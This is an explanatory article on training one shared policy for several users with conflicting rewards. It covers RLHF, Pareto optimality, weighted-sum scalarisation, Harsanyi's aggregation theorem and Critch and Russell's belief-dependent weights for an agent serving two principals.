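# Training one policy for several users with different rewards: weighted sums and fairness

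## One policy, several users and several rewards

An AI system that serves many people often follows one rule of behaviour for all of them, even when they would choose different ones. Some people want a blunt answer to a medical question and others want a gentle one. Two people who share a room may want different temperatures. Choosing one rule for people whose wishes conflict is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error against a score. It is also an old problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that joins the two fields.

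Developers of language models met this problem early. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a model trained on the judgements of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The paper concludes that nobody can align one system to everyone's preferences at once. In August 2025, after asking more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave by default, OpenAI similarly held that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, but that the defaults have a powerful effect.

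### Policy, reward and expected return

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response or action in each situation. A language model is a policy that assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. A reward is a number that scores a response for one user. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and two users value them as follows.

| Response | Reward to the first user | Reward to the second user |
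|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

Answer A might be blunt, C gentle and B somewhere in between. Each user can also stand for a group of users whom the developer treats as sharing one reward. In some calculations the two users count equally, and in others the first stands for 80% of the population.

The expected return of a policy for a user is the average total reward that the policy earns for that user. With a single prompt, one multiplies each response's reward by its probability and adds the results. If π is the policy and π(A) the probability it gives to A, the two users' expected returns are:

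J₁(π) = 10·π(A) + 7·π(B) + 0·π(C)

J₂(π) = 0·π(A) + 6·π(B) + 10·π(C)

A policy that always answers with B earns 7 for the first user and 6 for the second. A policy that chooses A or C with equal probability earns 5 on average for each user. With many prompts, the expected return also averages over the prompts.

Many tasks take several steps, and each action changes the situation, or state, for the next one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 at every step when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. After each action, the room warms or cools according to physics that the thermostat cannot alter. The return is the sum of the rewards over all steps, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count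 for less. The expected return is the average of that sum over all the ways events could unfold under the policy.

Suppose the room now has a second occupant, who wants 65°F. Over ten steps without discounting, a policy that holds the room at 70°F earns 10 for the first occupant and 0 for the second, and a policy that holds it at 65°F does the reverse. Splitting the time equally earns at most 5 for each, and less if the room is slow to change temperature. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form, with one environment, N users, a reward function rᵢ for each user i, and an expected return J(π; rᵢ) for each policy π and user i. Each reward function scores a whole trajectory, which is the full sequence of states and actions. A sum of step-by-step rewards is a special case.

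Training on human preferences is usually treated as a single-step problem. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and one reward arrives at the end with no discounting. A conversation of many turns needs the multi-step form. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves its results for single prompts first and then extends them to sequences. The single-step example with A, B and C also covers most of what matters.

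### How RLHF works, and where it assumes one reward

The table gives the rewards. In practice, developers can't observe people's rewards directly, so they estimate them from people's choices. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which follows the three-step pattern set by InstructGPT.

Developers start with a model that can continue any text and fine-tune it on good answers to prompts so that it gives usable responses to questions. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy.

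Next they show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they fit a reward model, a network that outputs one score for a prompt and a response together. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices. It assumes that the chance of preferring response y to response z is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(y) − r(z)

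A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. For the first user in the example, A is worth 3 more than B, so this user would choose A over B about 95 times in 100. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. For example, values of 110, 107 and 100 would predict the same choices as 10, 7 and 0.

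In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher with the reward model. The reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that pursues its score without restraint can drift towards responses that exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference policy π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over prompts x and the policy's responses y. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, takes the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its reference probability, and averages it over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree. A larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the reference. (Halpern and colleagues put 1/β in that place, so their β works the other way round.)

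When nothing else restricts the policy, this objective has an exact solution: each response's probability is its reference probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each, and the developers train on the first user's rewards alone. With β = 3, the trained policy gives A 71%, B 26% and C 3%, for an average reward of about 9.0 for the first user and 1.8 for the second. With β = 30, the penalty is much stronger and the probabilities stay closer to a third each, at 38%, 35% and 27%.

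The objective contains only one reward, r. Halpern and colleagues explain that standard RLHF treats the people who compare responses as interchangeable, and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. A pooled reward is fitted to everybody's comparisons without a record of who made them. When people want different things, such a reward already contains a decision about how to combine their wishes, and Zhong and colleagues object that this decision is left implicit in the fitting procedure. The data can also lack evidence of conflict. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT were each judged by only one contractor, for reasons of cost, so they can't show whether another contractor would have disagreed.

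RLHF is now one of several methods used on a language model after its initial training. Lambert lists it alongside fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It remains the main method for qualities such as tone and style, on which people can reasonably differ.

### Shared policies, group-conditioned policies and several objectives

Research on conflicting rewards covers three tasks that are easy to confuse, because much the same formulas serve for all of them.

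A shared policy does not take the user's identity as input, so both users in the example face the same probabilities of A, B and C. Raising the chance of C for the second user must therefore lower the chance of A or B for the first. Zhong and colleagues address this problem by seeking one collective policy instead of a collection of personalised ones.

A group-conditioned policy is a single trained model that receives the user's group along with the prompt and can answer different groups differently. It can give A to the first user and C to the second, so each gets 10. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes two ways to build one: put a description of the group in the prompt, or train on the group's data so that the model's parameters encode it. The InstructGPT paper (2022) had already proposed conditioning on groups, but it warned that such models could still affect wider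 society and that someone would have to decide whose preferences to condition on.

Conditioning removes the conflict only if the system has information about the user's group and each response matters only to the person who receives it. The first condition fails when the system needs a default for a new user. The second fails for the thermostat, because the room can have only one temperature even if the system has a perfect record of what both occupants want. It also fails for a public notice or a summary that a whole committee will read. Park and colleagues therefore treat personalisation and aggregation into a single model as separate problems with separate methods.

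The remaining case is one user who wants several things. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) lists helpfulness, harmlessness, faithfulness and conciseness as criteria that people hold together but that often compete. For instance, helpful answers tend to be long, which makes them less concise. *FIRM* (2025) reports an experiment on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness in which a baseline training method maximised conciseness to the detriment of the other two, while the paper's own method improved all three. One person can settle such a conflict, since the same person gains and loses by it. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), a method that produces a single policy is appropriate when the developer knows in advance how the user values each combination of results and does not expect that to change. Otherwise,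 the method should produce a set of policies for the user to choose from.

The mathematics for several objectives applies almost unchanged to several users. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) describes a policy by a list of expected returns, one for each objective and each with its own KL penalty. If each objective is replaced by a user, the same list describes a policy that serves several people. Conflicts between objectives and between users can also occur together. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, consider groups that share a set of objectives but weigh them differently. Methods built for one person's objectives are therefore useful for groups, but their justification may not transfer. A single user can choose to accept a duller answer because it is safer, but when a shared policy lowers one person's reward to raise another's, the person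 who loses may never have agreed to it. Of the three tasks, only training a shared policy forces this kind of compromise.

### Pareto optimality in the example

The returns can be plotted on a graph, with the first user's expected return on the horizontal axis and the second user's on the vertical axis. Response A is at (10, 0), B is at (7, 6) and C is at (0, 10). B is well above the straight line from A to C, on which the second user's return is only 3 when the first user's is 7.

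A policy that always gives the same response has its returns at one of these three points. A policy that mixes responses has returns that are averages of these points, so the mixtures fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. Tossing a coin between A and C gives (5, 5), the midpoint of the triangle's longest side. A group-conditioned policy can reach (10, 10), which is far outside the triangle.

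No response is best for both users, since each one's favourite is the other's worst, but some policies are still more defensible than others. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) defines Pareto dominance for objectives. Restated for users, one policy Pareto-dominates another if it gives every user at least as much reward and at least one user more. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Always answering with B dominates the coin toss, because it gives the users 7 and 6 instead of 5 each. Responses A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, and so are mixtures of A with B and of B with C. Any policy that gives both A and C some probability is dominated, because shifting probability from those two to B in the right proportion would help both users.

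The frontier consists of the two sides of the triangle that meet at B, and the Pareto optimal policies are the ones that reach it. Moving along it from A to B lowers the first user's reward by 3 and raises the second user's by 6. Moving from B to C lowers the first user's reward by another 7 and raises the second user's by only 4.

This shape depends on the numbers. Zhong and colleagues use a similar example in which each extreme response is worth 1 to one party and 0 to the other, and the middle response is worth ½ to both. Their middle response lies on the line between the extremes, so tossing a coin to choose between the extremes would give each party the same expected return. In the running example, B is better for both users than such a coin toss, so a developer has a reason to look for responses like B before arguing about how to divide the losses.

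Pareto optimality only rules out policies that could be improved for one user without making another worse off. Always answering with A is Pareto optimal, even though the second user gets 0. To choose among Pareto optimal policies, a developer must first learn each group's reward, because real users' rewards are not given in advance. The developer must then put those rewards on a common scale, because a person's comparisons look the same whether the underlying rewards are 10, 7 and 0 or 110, 107 and 100. Next, the developer can pick out a policy by choosing weights, because under certain conditions every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the users' rewards. Alternatively, the developer can adopt a fairness criterion, such as making the worst-off group's return as high as possible. The developer then trains the policy and measures what each group received.

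## Why the best shared policies maximise a weighted sum of rewards

Suppose a developer already knows what A, B and C are worth to both users. The developer gives the first user a weight of w and the second user a weight of 1 − w, and scores each policy by the weighted sum of the two expected returns:

w·J₁(π) + (1 − w)·J₂(π)

Looking for the policy with the highest score is called linear scalarisation. If the developer can choose any policy, including ones that pick responses at random, then every Pareto optimal policy has the highest score under some choice of weights. The proof relies on three facts: expected returns are linear, the returns that policies can reach form a convex set, and a straight line can touch a convex set at any point on its edge.

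### One reward in place of several

In the example, collecting the terms for each response turns the weighted sum into:

π(A)·10w + π(B)·(6 + w) + π(C)·10(1 − w)

This is the policy's expected return for one imaginary user who values A at 10w, B at 6 + w and C at 10(1 − w). The developer can therefore combine the rewards first and then train as if there were only one user. The best response depends on w:

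| Weight on the first user | Combined reward of A | Combined reward of B | Combined reward of C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 6.2 | 8 | C |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 | B |
| 0.8 | 8 | 6.8 | 2 | A |

The last row fits a developer who weights users by their numbers when the first user stands for 80% of the population.

Tasks with many steps need one more idea, the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. A thermostat that spends six of ten steps near 70°F and four near 65°F earns 6 for the first occupant and 4 for the second, whatever the order of those steps. In general, let θₕ(s, a) be the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. User i's expected return is then a sum over all steps, states and actions:

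Jᵢ(π) = Σ θₕ(s, a)·rᵢ(s, a)

Every user's return is a linear function of the same θ. A weighted sum of the returns is therefore the return for a single reward, the same weighted sum of the users' rewards at each step. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the thermostat would earn 0.6 for each step near 70°F and 0.4 for each step near 65°F.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, point out that maximising a weighted sum is attractive in practice because it is an ordinary single-objective problem, which standard reinforcement learning can solve. Most other ways of combining returns lack this property. If the developer multiplies the users' returns together, for example, the score is no longer a sum of per-step rewards, which the usual algorithms require.

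Because the weights add up to 1, subtracting the KL penalty β·KL from each user's return subtracts it exactly once from the weighted sum. This gives the usual RLHF objective with the combined reward in place of r.

### Mixing policies mixes their returns

Suppose the developer tosses a coin at the start, picks one of two policies accordingly and follows it to the end. Each user's expected return is then the average of what the two policies earn for that user. If the coin picks policy π with probability α and policy π′ otherwise, then for every user i:

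Jᵢ(mixture) = α·Jᵢ(π) + (1 − α)·Jᵢ(π′)

So if policies can reach two points on the graph of returns, they can also reach every point on the straight line between them. A set with this property is convex.

When the numbers of states, actions and steps are finite, the set is also a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. The triangle in the example is one. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove this with the occupancy measure. Any θ that comes from a policy obeys a short list of linear conditions:

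- No probability is negative, and the probabilities at each step add up to 1.
- At the first step, all the probability is on the starting state.
- The probability of being in a state at the next step equals the total probability of arriving there from the current step.

Conversely, any θ that satisfies these conditions comes from some policy. Dividing θₕ(s, a) by the total probability of being in state s at step h gives the policy's probability of taking action a there. In states it never reaches, the policy can take any action. Finitely many linear conditions on probabilities define a polytope, and since returns are linear in θ, the set of returns is a polytope too.

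The corners of the set come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove this for discounted rewards in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, and Luo and Pappas for long-run averages. Luo and Pappas add that with K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can reach any point on the frontier, so two users never need a mixture of more than two policies.

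Averaging two policies' action probabilities in each state does not generally average their returns, because the policies may visit the states at different rates. Luo and Pappas give the correction for two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. Suppose the first policy spends half its time in that state and the second spends a quarter. To reach the midpoint of their returns, the mixed policy must take the first policy's action on two thirds of its visits to that state. Tossing a coin once at the start to choose which policy to follow throughout avoids this calculation.

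Training a language model with a limit on the length of prompts and responses is also a finite problem, although its polytope has an enormous number of corners. A single network of fixed size may not be able to reproduce a given mixture, but a system can always choose at random between two trained models.

### A supporting line gives the weights

Response B is at (7, 6) on the graph. The points that are better for both users form a quadrant above and to the right of B, with its corner there. B is Pareto optimal, so no policy reaches a point inside this quadrant. The quadrant and the triangle are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line can separate them. The line must pass through B, because B is both a point of the triangle and the corner of the quadrant. It cannot slope upwards, or it would cut into the quadrant.

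The whole triangle is on or below a downward-sloping line through B. This line has the equation w·x + (1 − w)·y = constant, where x and y are the two users' returns and w is between 0 and 1, so no policy can have a higher weighted sum than B with weights w and 1 − w. Mathematicians call this a supporting line, and its slope determines the weights.

In the example, moving from A to B gains the second user 2 for each unit that the first user loses. Moving from B to C gains the second user only 4/7 for each unit lost. A line through B touches the triangle only at B if its steepness, w/(1 − w), is between 4/7 and 2, which means that w is between 4/11 (about 0.36) and 2/3. With equal weights, the line is x + y = 13, while A and C both lie on x + y = 10. If w is above 2/3, the best response is A, and if it is below 4/11, the best is C. At exactly 2/3 or 4/11, two neighbouring responses and all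 their mixtures tie. With three users the line becomes a plane, and with more users a hyperplane, but the argument is the same and each user still gets one weight.

The converse is easier to prove and does not need convexity. If one policy dominates another, it gives at least one user more reward and no user less, so its weighted sum is higher whenever all the weights are positive. A policy that maximises such a sum is therefore Pareto optimal.

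Qiu and colleagues combine the two directions in one proposition for finite problems. To state it they use a looser standard: a policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy gives every user strictly more. When the developer can use random policies, two statements hold:

- The policies that maximise a weighted sum for some strictly positive weights are exactly the Pareto optimal ones.
- The policies that maximise a weighted sum for some non-negative weights are exactly the weakly Pareto optimal ones.

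If the developer allows only deterministic policies, the maximisers still meet these standards, but some Pareto optimal policies may not maximise any weighted sum.

A model's expected return is an average over prompts, so the proposition implies that a Pareto optimal policy must maximise the weighted sum on each prompt with the same weights. Suppose two prompts are equally common and both offer responses with the rewards of A, B and C. A developer who tries to be even-handed by choosing A on one prompt and C on the other gives each user 5 on average, whereas choosing B on both gives them 7 and 6. Taking turns is worse for both users because no single w justifies both choices. A maximises the weighted sum only if w is at least 2/3, and C only if w is at most 4/11.

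A policy that maximises a sum with fixed weights can still favour different users on different prompts when the stakes differ. Suppose another prompt has two possible responses, one worth 1 to the first user and nothing to the second, and one worth 10 to the second user and nothing to the first. With equal weights, the policy chooses the response worth 10. The first user loses only 1 on this prompt and can gain on prompts that matter more to them.

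### Zero weights and curved frontiers

If a user's weight is zero, the weighted sum does not distinguish a policy that helps this user without hurting anyone else from one that does not. An example from Qiu and colleagues has five possible actions and two rewards. One action earns 0.8 and 0.2, and another earns 0.8 and 0.7. If all the weight is on the first reward, these two actions tie for best, although one earns 0.5 less of the second reward. That action is weakly Pareto optimal, since no alternative improves both rewards, but it is not Pareto optimal, since the other action improves the second reward without lowering the first. Even a weight of 0.01 on the second reward gives the other action a higher score.

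With a zero weight, the selected policy is still Pareto optimal if the favoured user has a single best policy. In the running example, putting all the weight on the first user selects A, which is Pareto optimal because every other response would give that user a lower reward.

In a polytope, a developer never needs a zero weight to reach a Pareto optimal policy. At A, for example, the first user loses at least half a unit for each unit the second user gains, so A is still best when the second user has any positive weight up to one third. The same holds at every point on a polytope's frontier. Only finitely many edges and sides meet there, so the loss for each unit another user gains cannot shrink towards zero.

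On a curved frontier, a Pareto optimal point can require giving one user zero weight. If the attainable returns fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), the point (1, 0) is Pareto optimal because it is the only point that is best for the first user. Moving along the circle to about (0.995, 0.1) lowers the first user's return by 0.005 and raises the second's by 0.1. A shorter move, to about (0.99995, 0.01), lowers the first's by only 0.00005 and raises the second's by 0.01, which is a better ratio. For any positive weight on the second user, however small, some move raises the weighted sum, so only weights of 1 and 0 select (1, 0). Li and colleagues state a lemma that strictly positive weights reach every Pareto optimal point of any set. The disc is a counterexample, but the lemma is true of polytopes, which are the sets they study.

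Curved sets do occur in RLHF. With β = 3, training on the first user's rewards alone gave A 71%, B 26% and C 3%, and this policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.41. If a developer rules out any policy with a larger divergence, this one is the unique best remaining policy for the first user, so it is Pareto optimal. But any positive weight on the second user selects a slightly different policy. This hardly matters in practice, since a very small weight selects a policy very close to the first user's best.

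A KL penalty has a larger effect. With equal weights and β = 3, the trained policy answers with B 45% of the time and with A and C 27% each, for average rewards of about 5.9 and 5.5. Always answering with B would earn 7 and 6. The trained policy is Pareto optimal only if each user's return includes the penalty, because its rewards alone put it inside the triangle. A smaller penalty brings it closer to the frontier. With β = 0.3, it answers with B about 99% of the time.

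### The Polytope Lemma for two principals

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the same geometry to an agent that acts for two principals, who might be people, companies or states. The agent may be unable to observe the state of its environment directly, but it remembers everything it has observed and done. Each principal's utility can depend on the whole sequence of states, so it need not be a sum of per-step rewards.

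Critch and Russell assume that the agent can choose at random among policies at the start and then keep to its choice. Expected utilities therefore mix in the same proportions as the policies, and the attainable pairs of expected utilities form a closed convex polytope. Their Polytope Lemma follows: a policy is Pareto optimal for the two principals if and only if there are weights w¹ and w², both at least 0 and adding up to 1, such that the policy maximises

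w¹·E¹[U¹; π] + w²·E²[U²; π]

Here Eʲ[Uʲ; π] is the utility that principal j expects from policy π. As in the proof for B, every Pareto optimal policy maximises the sum for some such weights. The other half of the lemma needs a small correction to require strictly positive weights. A policy that maximises the sum with a zero weight may be only weakly Pareto optimal, like the wasteful action in the example from Qiu and colleagues.

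The lemma extends the reduction to rewards for whole trajectories, such as a rating of an entire conversation. It also holds when the two principals disagree about how the world works, because each principal's expected reward is calculated with that principal's own probabilities. But when they disagree, it can be wrong for the agent to apply the same weights after each new observation.

### Harsanyi's theorem

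In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a weighted sum by a different route. Instead of a set of policies, he considered preferences over prospects, which are lotteries over possible outcomes. His theorem has three assumptions:

- Each individual's preferences over prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The preferences of society, or of a planner who judges on its behalf, satisfy them too.
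- If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is also indifferent. This condition is Pareto indifference.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four axioms of expected utility theory. Completeness means that, of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that the ranking has no cycles. Independence means that adding the same chance of a third prospect to each of two prospects does not change which is better. Continuity rules out prospects so good or so bad that no probability of them, however small, could be offset. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility function.

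Given the three assumptions, society's utility U must have the following form, as Mongin (1994) states it:

U = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities, a₁ to aₙ are their weights, and b is a constant that does not affect the ranking. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) judged Harsanyi's proof faulty and supplied another, so the theorem does not depend on the original.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the reasoning with two people who are to receive fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0 for each of them. An apple is worth a to Ann, and a strawberry is worth s to Bob. Society's utility is 0 if both get coconuts. Now compare two prospects:

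- A coin toss decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts.
- A coin toss decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

In both prospects Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each of them is indifferent between the prospects, so society must be indifferent too. If U(x, y) is society's utility when Ann's is x and Bob's is y, then ½·U(a, s) = ½·U(a, 0) + ½·U(0, s), and therefore:

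U(a, s) = U(a, 0) + U(0, s)

By the definition of a, Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, society must also be indifferent, so U(a, 0) = a·U(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives U(0, s) = s·U(0, 1). Society's utility is therefore a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities. Ann's weight, U(1, 0), is the social value of giving her a banana and Bob a coconut, and Bob's weight, U(0, 1), is the social value of giving him a banana and Ann a coconut.

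This proof uses outcomes in which one person does as well as possible and the other as badly as possible, but the theorem holds without them. Pareto indifference means that society's utility depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Under the expected utility axioms, society's utility for a mixture of two prospects is the average of its utilities for the two, weighted by their probabilities. Any function that preserves weighted averages in this way over a convex set is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

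Pareto indifference alone does not make the weights positive. A society that counted Ann's gains as losses would still be indifferent whenever Ann and Bob both were. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) gives the modern statement, in which the weights are non-negative if society also ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every individual does. The weights can all be positive if society must prefer any prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody. These conditions also appear in John Weymark's version, restated in Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. In that version, the weights for given utility functions are unique if, for each person, there is a pair of prospects between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not.

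The assumptions are open to dispute, especially by people who care about equality. If the running example also had a response D worth 5 to each user, both users would be indifferent between D and a coin toss between A and C, which also gives each an expected 5. Pareto indifference would therefore require society to be indifferent too. But D treats the users equally, while the coin toss is certain to give one of them 10 and the other nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept Pareto conditions for certain outcomes and reject them for uncertain prospects. Others reject the independence axiom.

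*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a society violates the Pareto conditions by at most a fixed amount, some weighted sum is within half that amount of its utility function. For example, if the society rates A and C at 5 and D at 5.2, the violation is 0.2. A weighted sum plus a constant can rate all three at 5.1, which is within 0.1 of each of the society's ratings. This guarantee is of little use to someone who strongly prefers equal outcomes, because the permitted error grows with the violation.

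### How the two results differ

The supporting-line proof starts from a set of attainable returns. Its only assumption about how people rank policies is that nobody should choose a dominated one. Different Pareto optimal policies may need different weights. The forum post *A fungibility theorem* similarly argues that a theorem of this kind gives a person with several values a reason to maximise a weighted sum, whereas the usual axioms of expected utility only describe someone who already maximises something.

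Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single social preference over all prospects, and its weights are the same for every choice that preference covers. His version also fixes the individuals' utility functions, but Coulhon and Mongin, and later Mongin, proved related results about rules that turn any list of individual utilities into a social one. Harsanyi also assumes a setting of risk in which everyone accepts the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that his theorems do not carry over to cases where people's beliefs may differ.

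A developer can reject Harsanyi's assumptions and still choose a policy that maximises a weighted sum. For example, a developer might rank policies by the expected return of the worst-off user. A and C each leave one user with 0, so they rank equally. The expected utility axioms require a coin toss between two equally good prospects to be exactly as good as either, but this developer prefers a coin toss between A and C because it gives both users an expected 5. No single weighted sum can reproduce the whole ranking, but the top-ranked policy is on the frontier of the triangle, so it maximises some weighted sum.

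### Where the values of the weights come from

Neither result determines the weights. In the example, every w between 0 and 1 leads to a Pareto optimal policy, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.8. Harsanyi's theorem derives the weights from a social preference that somebody must already have, so a planner who cannot judge how good it is to give Ann a banana and Bob a coconut cannot find Ann's weight. Critch and Russell accordingly describe the weights as the answer to how much the agent should prioritise each principal.

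The choice of weights determines how to trade one user's losses against another's gains. With w = 0.8, the developer would take up to 4 units of reward from the second user to give 1 to the first. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on what a unit means for each of them. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to an AI acting for many people, fixes one utility function for each person before adding them up. This is necessary because doubling a person's utility function leaves their preferences unchanged but doubles their influence on the sum.

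## When a fixed set of weights is not enough

Combining users' rewards into a single weighted reward assumes that all users judge policies by the same probabilities and discount the future at the same rate. It also assumes that the system can choose at random and that its network can represent any policy. If users disagree about the facts or differ in patience, the best policies still maximise a weighted sum of the returns that users expect at the start, but the weights on their rewards have to change as events unfold. If the system cannot randomise or its network is too small, some Pareto optimal policies do not maximise any weighted sum.

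### A bet about a cake

Critch and Russell give an example of users with different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

An even split gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Alternatively, the robot could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob also expects 27 under his own probabilities, so both prefer this bet to the even split.

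A robot that applies fixed weights r and 1 − r after seeing the cake cannot carry out the bet. Its weighted sum is 30r if it gives Alice everything, 20 if it splits the cake and 30(1 − r) if it gives Bob everything. The colour doesn't affect these sums, so Alice gets every cake if r is above 2/3, Bob gets every cake if r is below 1/3, and they split every cake if r is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could let the colour decide, but one person would still expect at most 20.

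Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal only if, at every step, the agent maximises

w¹ · P¹(o | a) · E¹[U¹] + w² · P²(o | a) · E²[U²]

Here Pʲ(o | a) is the probability that principal j originally gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given the agent's actions. Eʲ[Uʲ] is the utility that principal j would expect after learning those observations. The agent therefore multiplies each principal's starting weight by Pʲ(o | a), which measures how well that principal predicted the observations.

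Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice gave red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so their rescaled weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it evenly scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the whole cake, as the bet requires.

A milder disagreement would not produce a bet. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, a red cake would give Alice a weight of 0.6, below 2/3, and the robot would split the cake. Both would want this in advance, because each would expect only 18 from the bet.

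The shifts accumulate. Suppose the robot divides a cake every day, and Alice and Bob both treat the days as independent and never revise their forecasts. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 9, and each green cake divides it by 9. Alice gets the whole cake whenever there have been more red cakes than green ones, so if the first three cakes are red and the fourth is green, she gets all of the fourth too.

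The starting weights w¹ and w² are the fixed weights of the Polytope Lemma. When the principals have the same beliefs, they agree on the probability of every observation, so the agent can keep using the starting weights. Harsanyi's weighted sum is this special case. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researchers who argue for aggregating preferences usually appeal to Harsanyi's theorem.

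### Should an agent settle such bets?

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, argues that principals who refuse these shifts miss a chance for both to be better off in expectation. Critch's larger aim is to make joint ownership attractive, so that two countries might share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own.

However, the gains from the bet depend on incompatible beliefs. Alice and Bob together expect 54 from it, but it always delivers 30 in total, while the even split delivers 40. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, therefore propose a stricter test for an improvement. Everyone affected must prefer the change, and there must be a single belief under which they would all prefer it. The cake bet fails this test against the even split. If p is a shared probability of red,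 Alice gains only if 30p is more than 20, and Bob gains only if 30(1 − p) is more than 20, so p would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/3.

People with different beliefs can still share risks under this test. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, and an investor thinks it has a 30% chance. Success would bring $10 million, and failure would lose the $1 million invested. The investor provides the $1 million in return for half the profit. Even at a 30% chance of success, the investor's expected gain is $0.8 million. The deal passes the test because both would also want it if they shared the belief that the chance was 90%.

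In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that a unanimous preference does not bind a policy-maker when people hold it for different reasons. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example of such spurious agreement between two politicians who consider the same set of beliefs possible.

A developer who accepts this objection could keep the weights fixed and evaluate every policy with one set of probabilities, perhaps the AI system's own. Pitis (2023) leans towards this approach in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. He points out that settling the principals' bets is bad for them collectively when the agent is better informed than they are, and suggests trying to bring their probabilities closer together.

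The drawback is that the agent will sometimes reject a policy that every principal prefers. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier proofs that this conflict is general. If people's beliefs differ and society must maximise expected utility, respecting every unanimous preference makes one person a dictator. The paper also proves a similar result for a broader class of preferences. Critch and Russell's agent avoids dictatorship because the value it places on giving Alice cake depends on the cake's colour, which standard expected utility theory does not allow.

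Their theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is a demanding assumption, because Alice would probably revise her forecast if she learned that Bob had phoned the bakery. Critch suggests that principals might trade information for weight, and warns that they may have reasons to misreport their beliefs.

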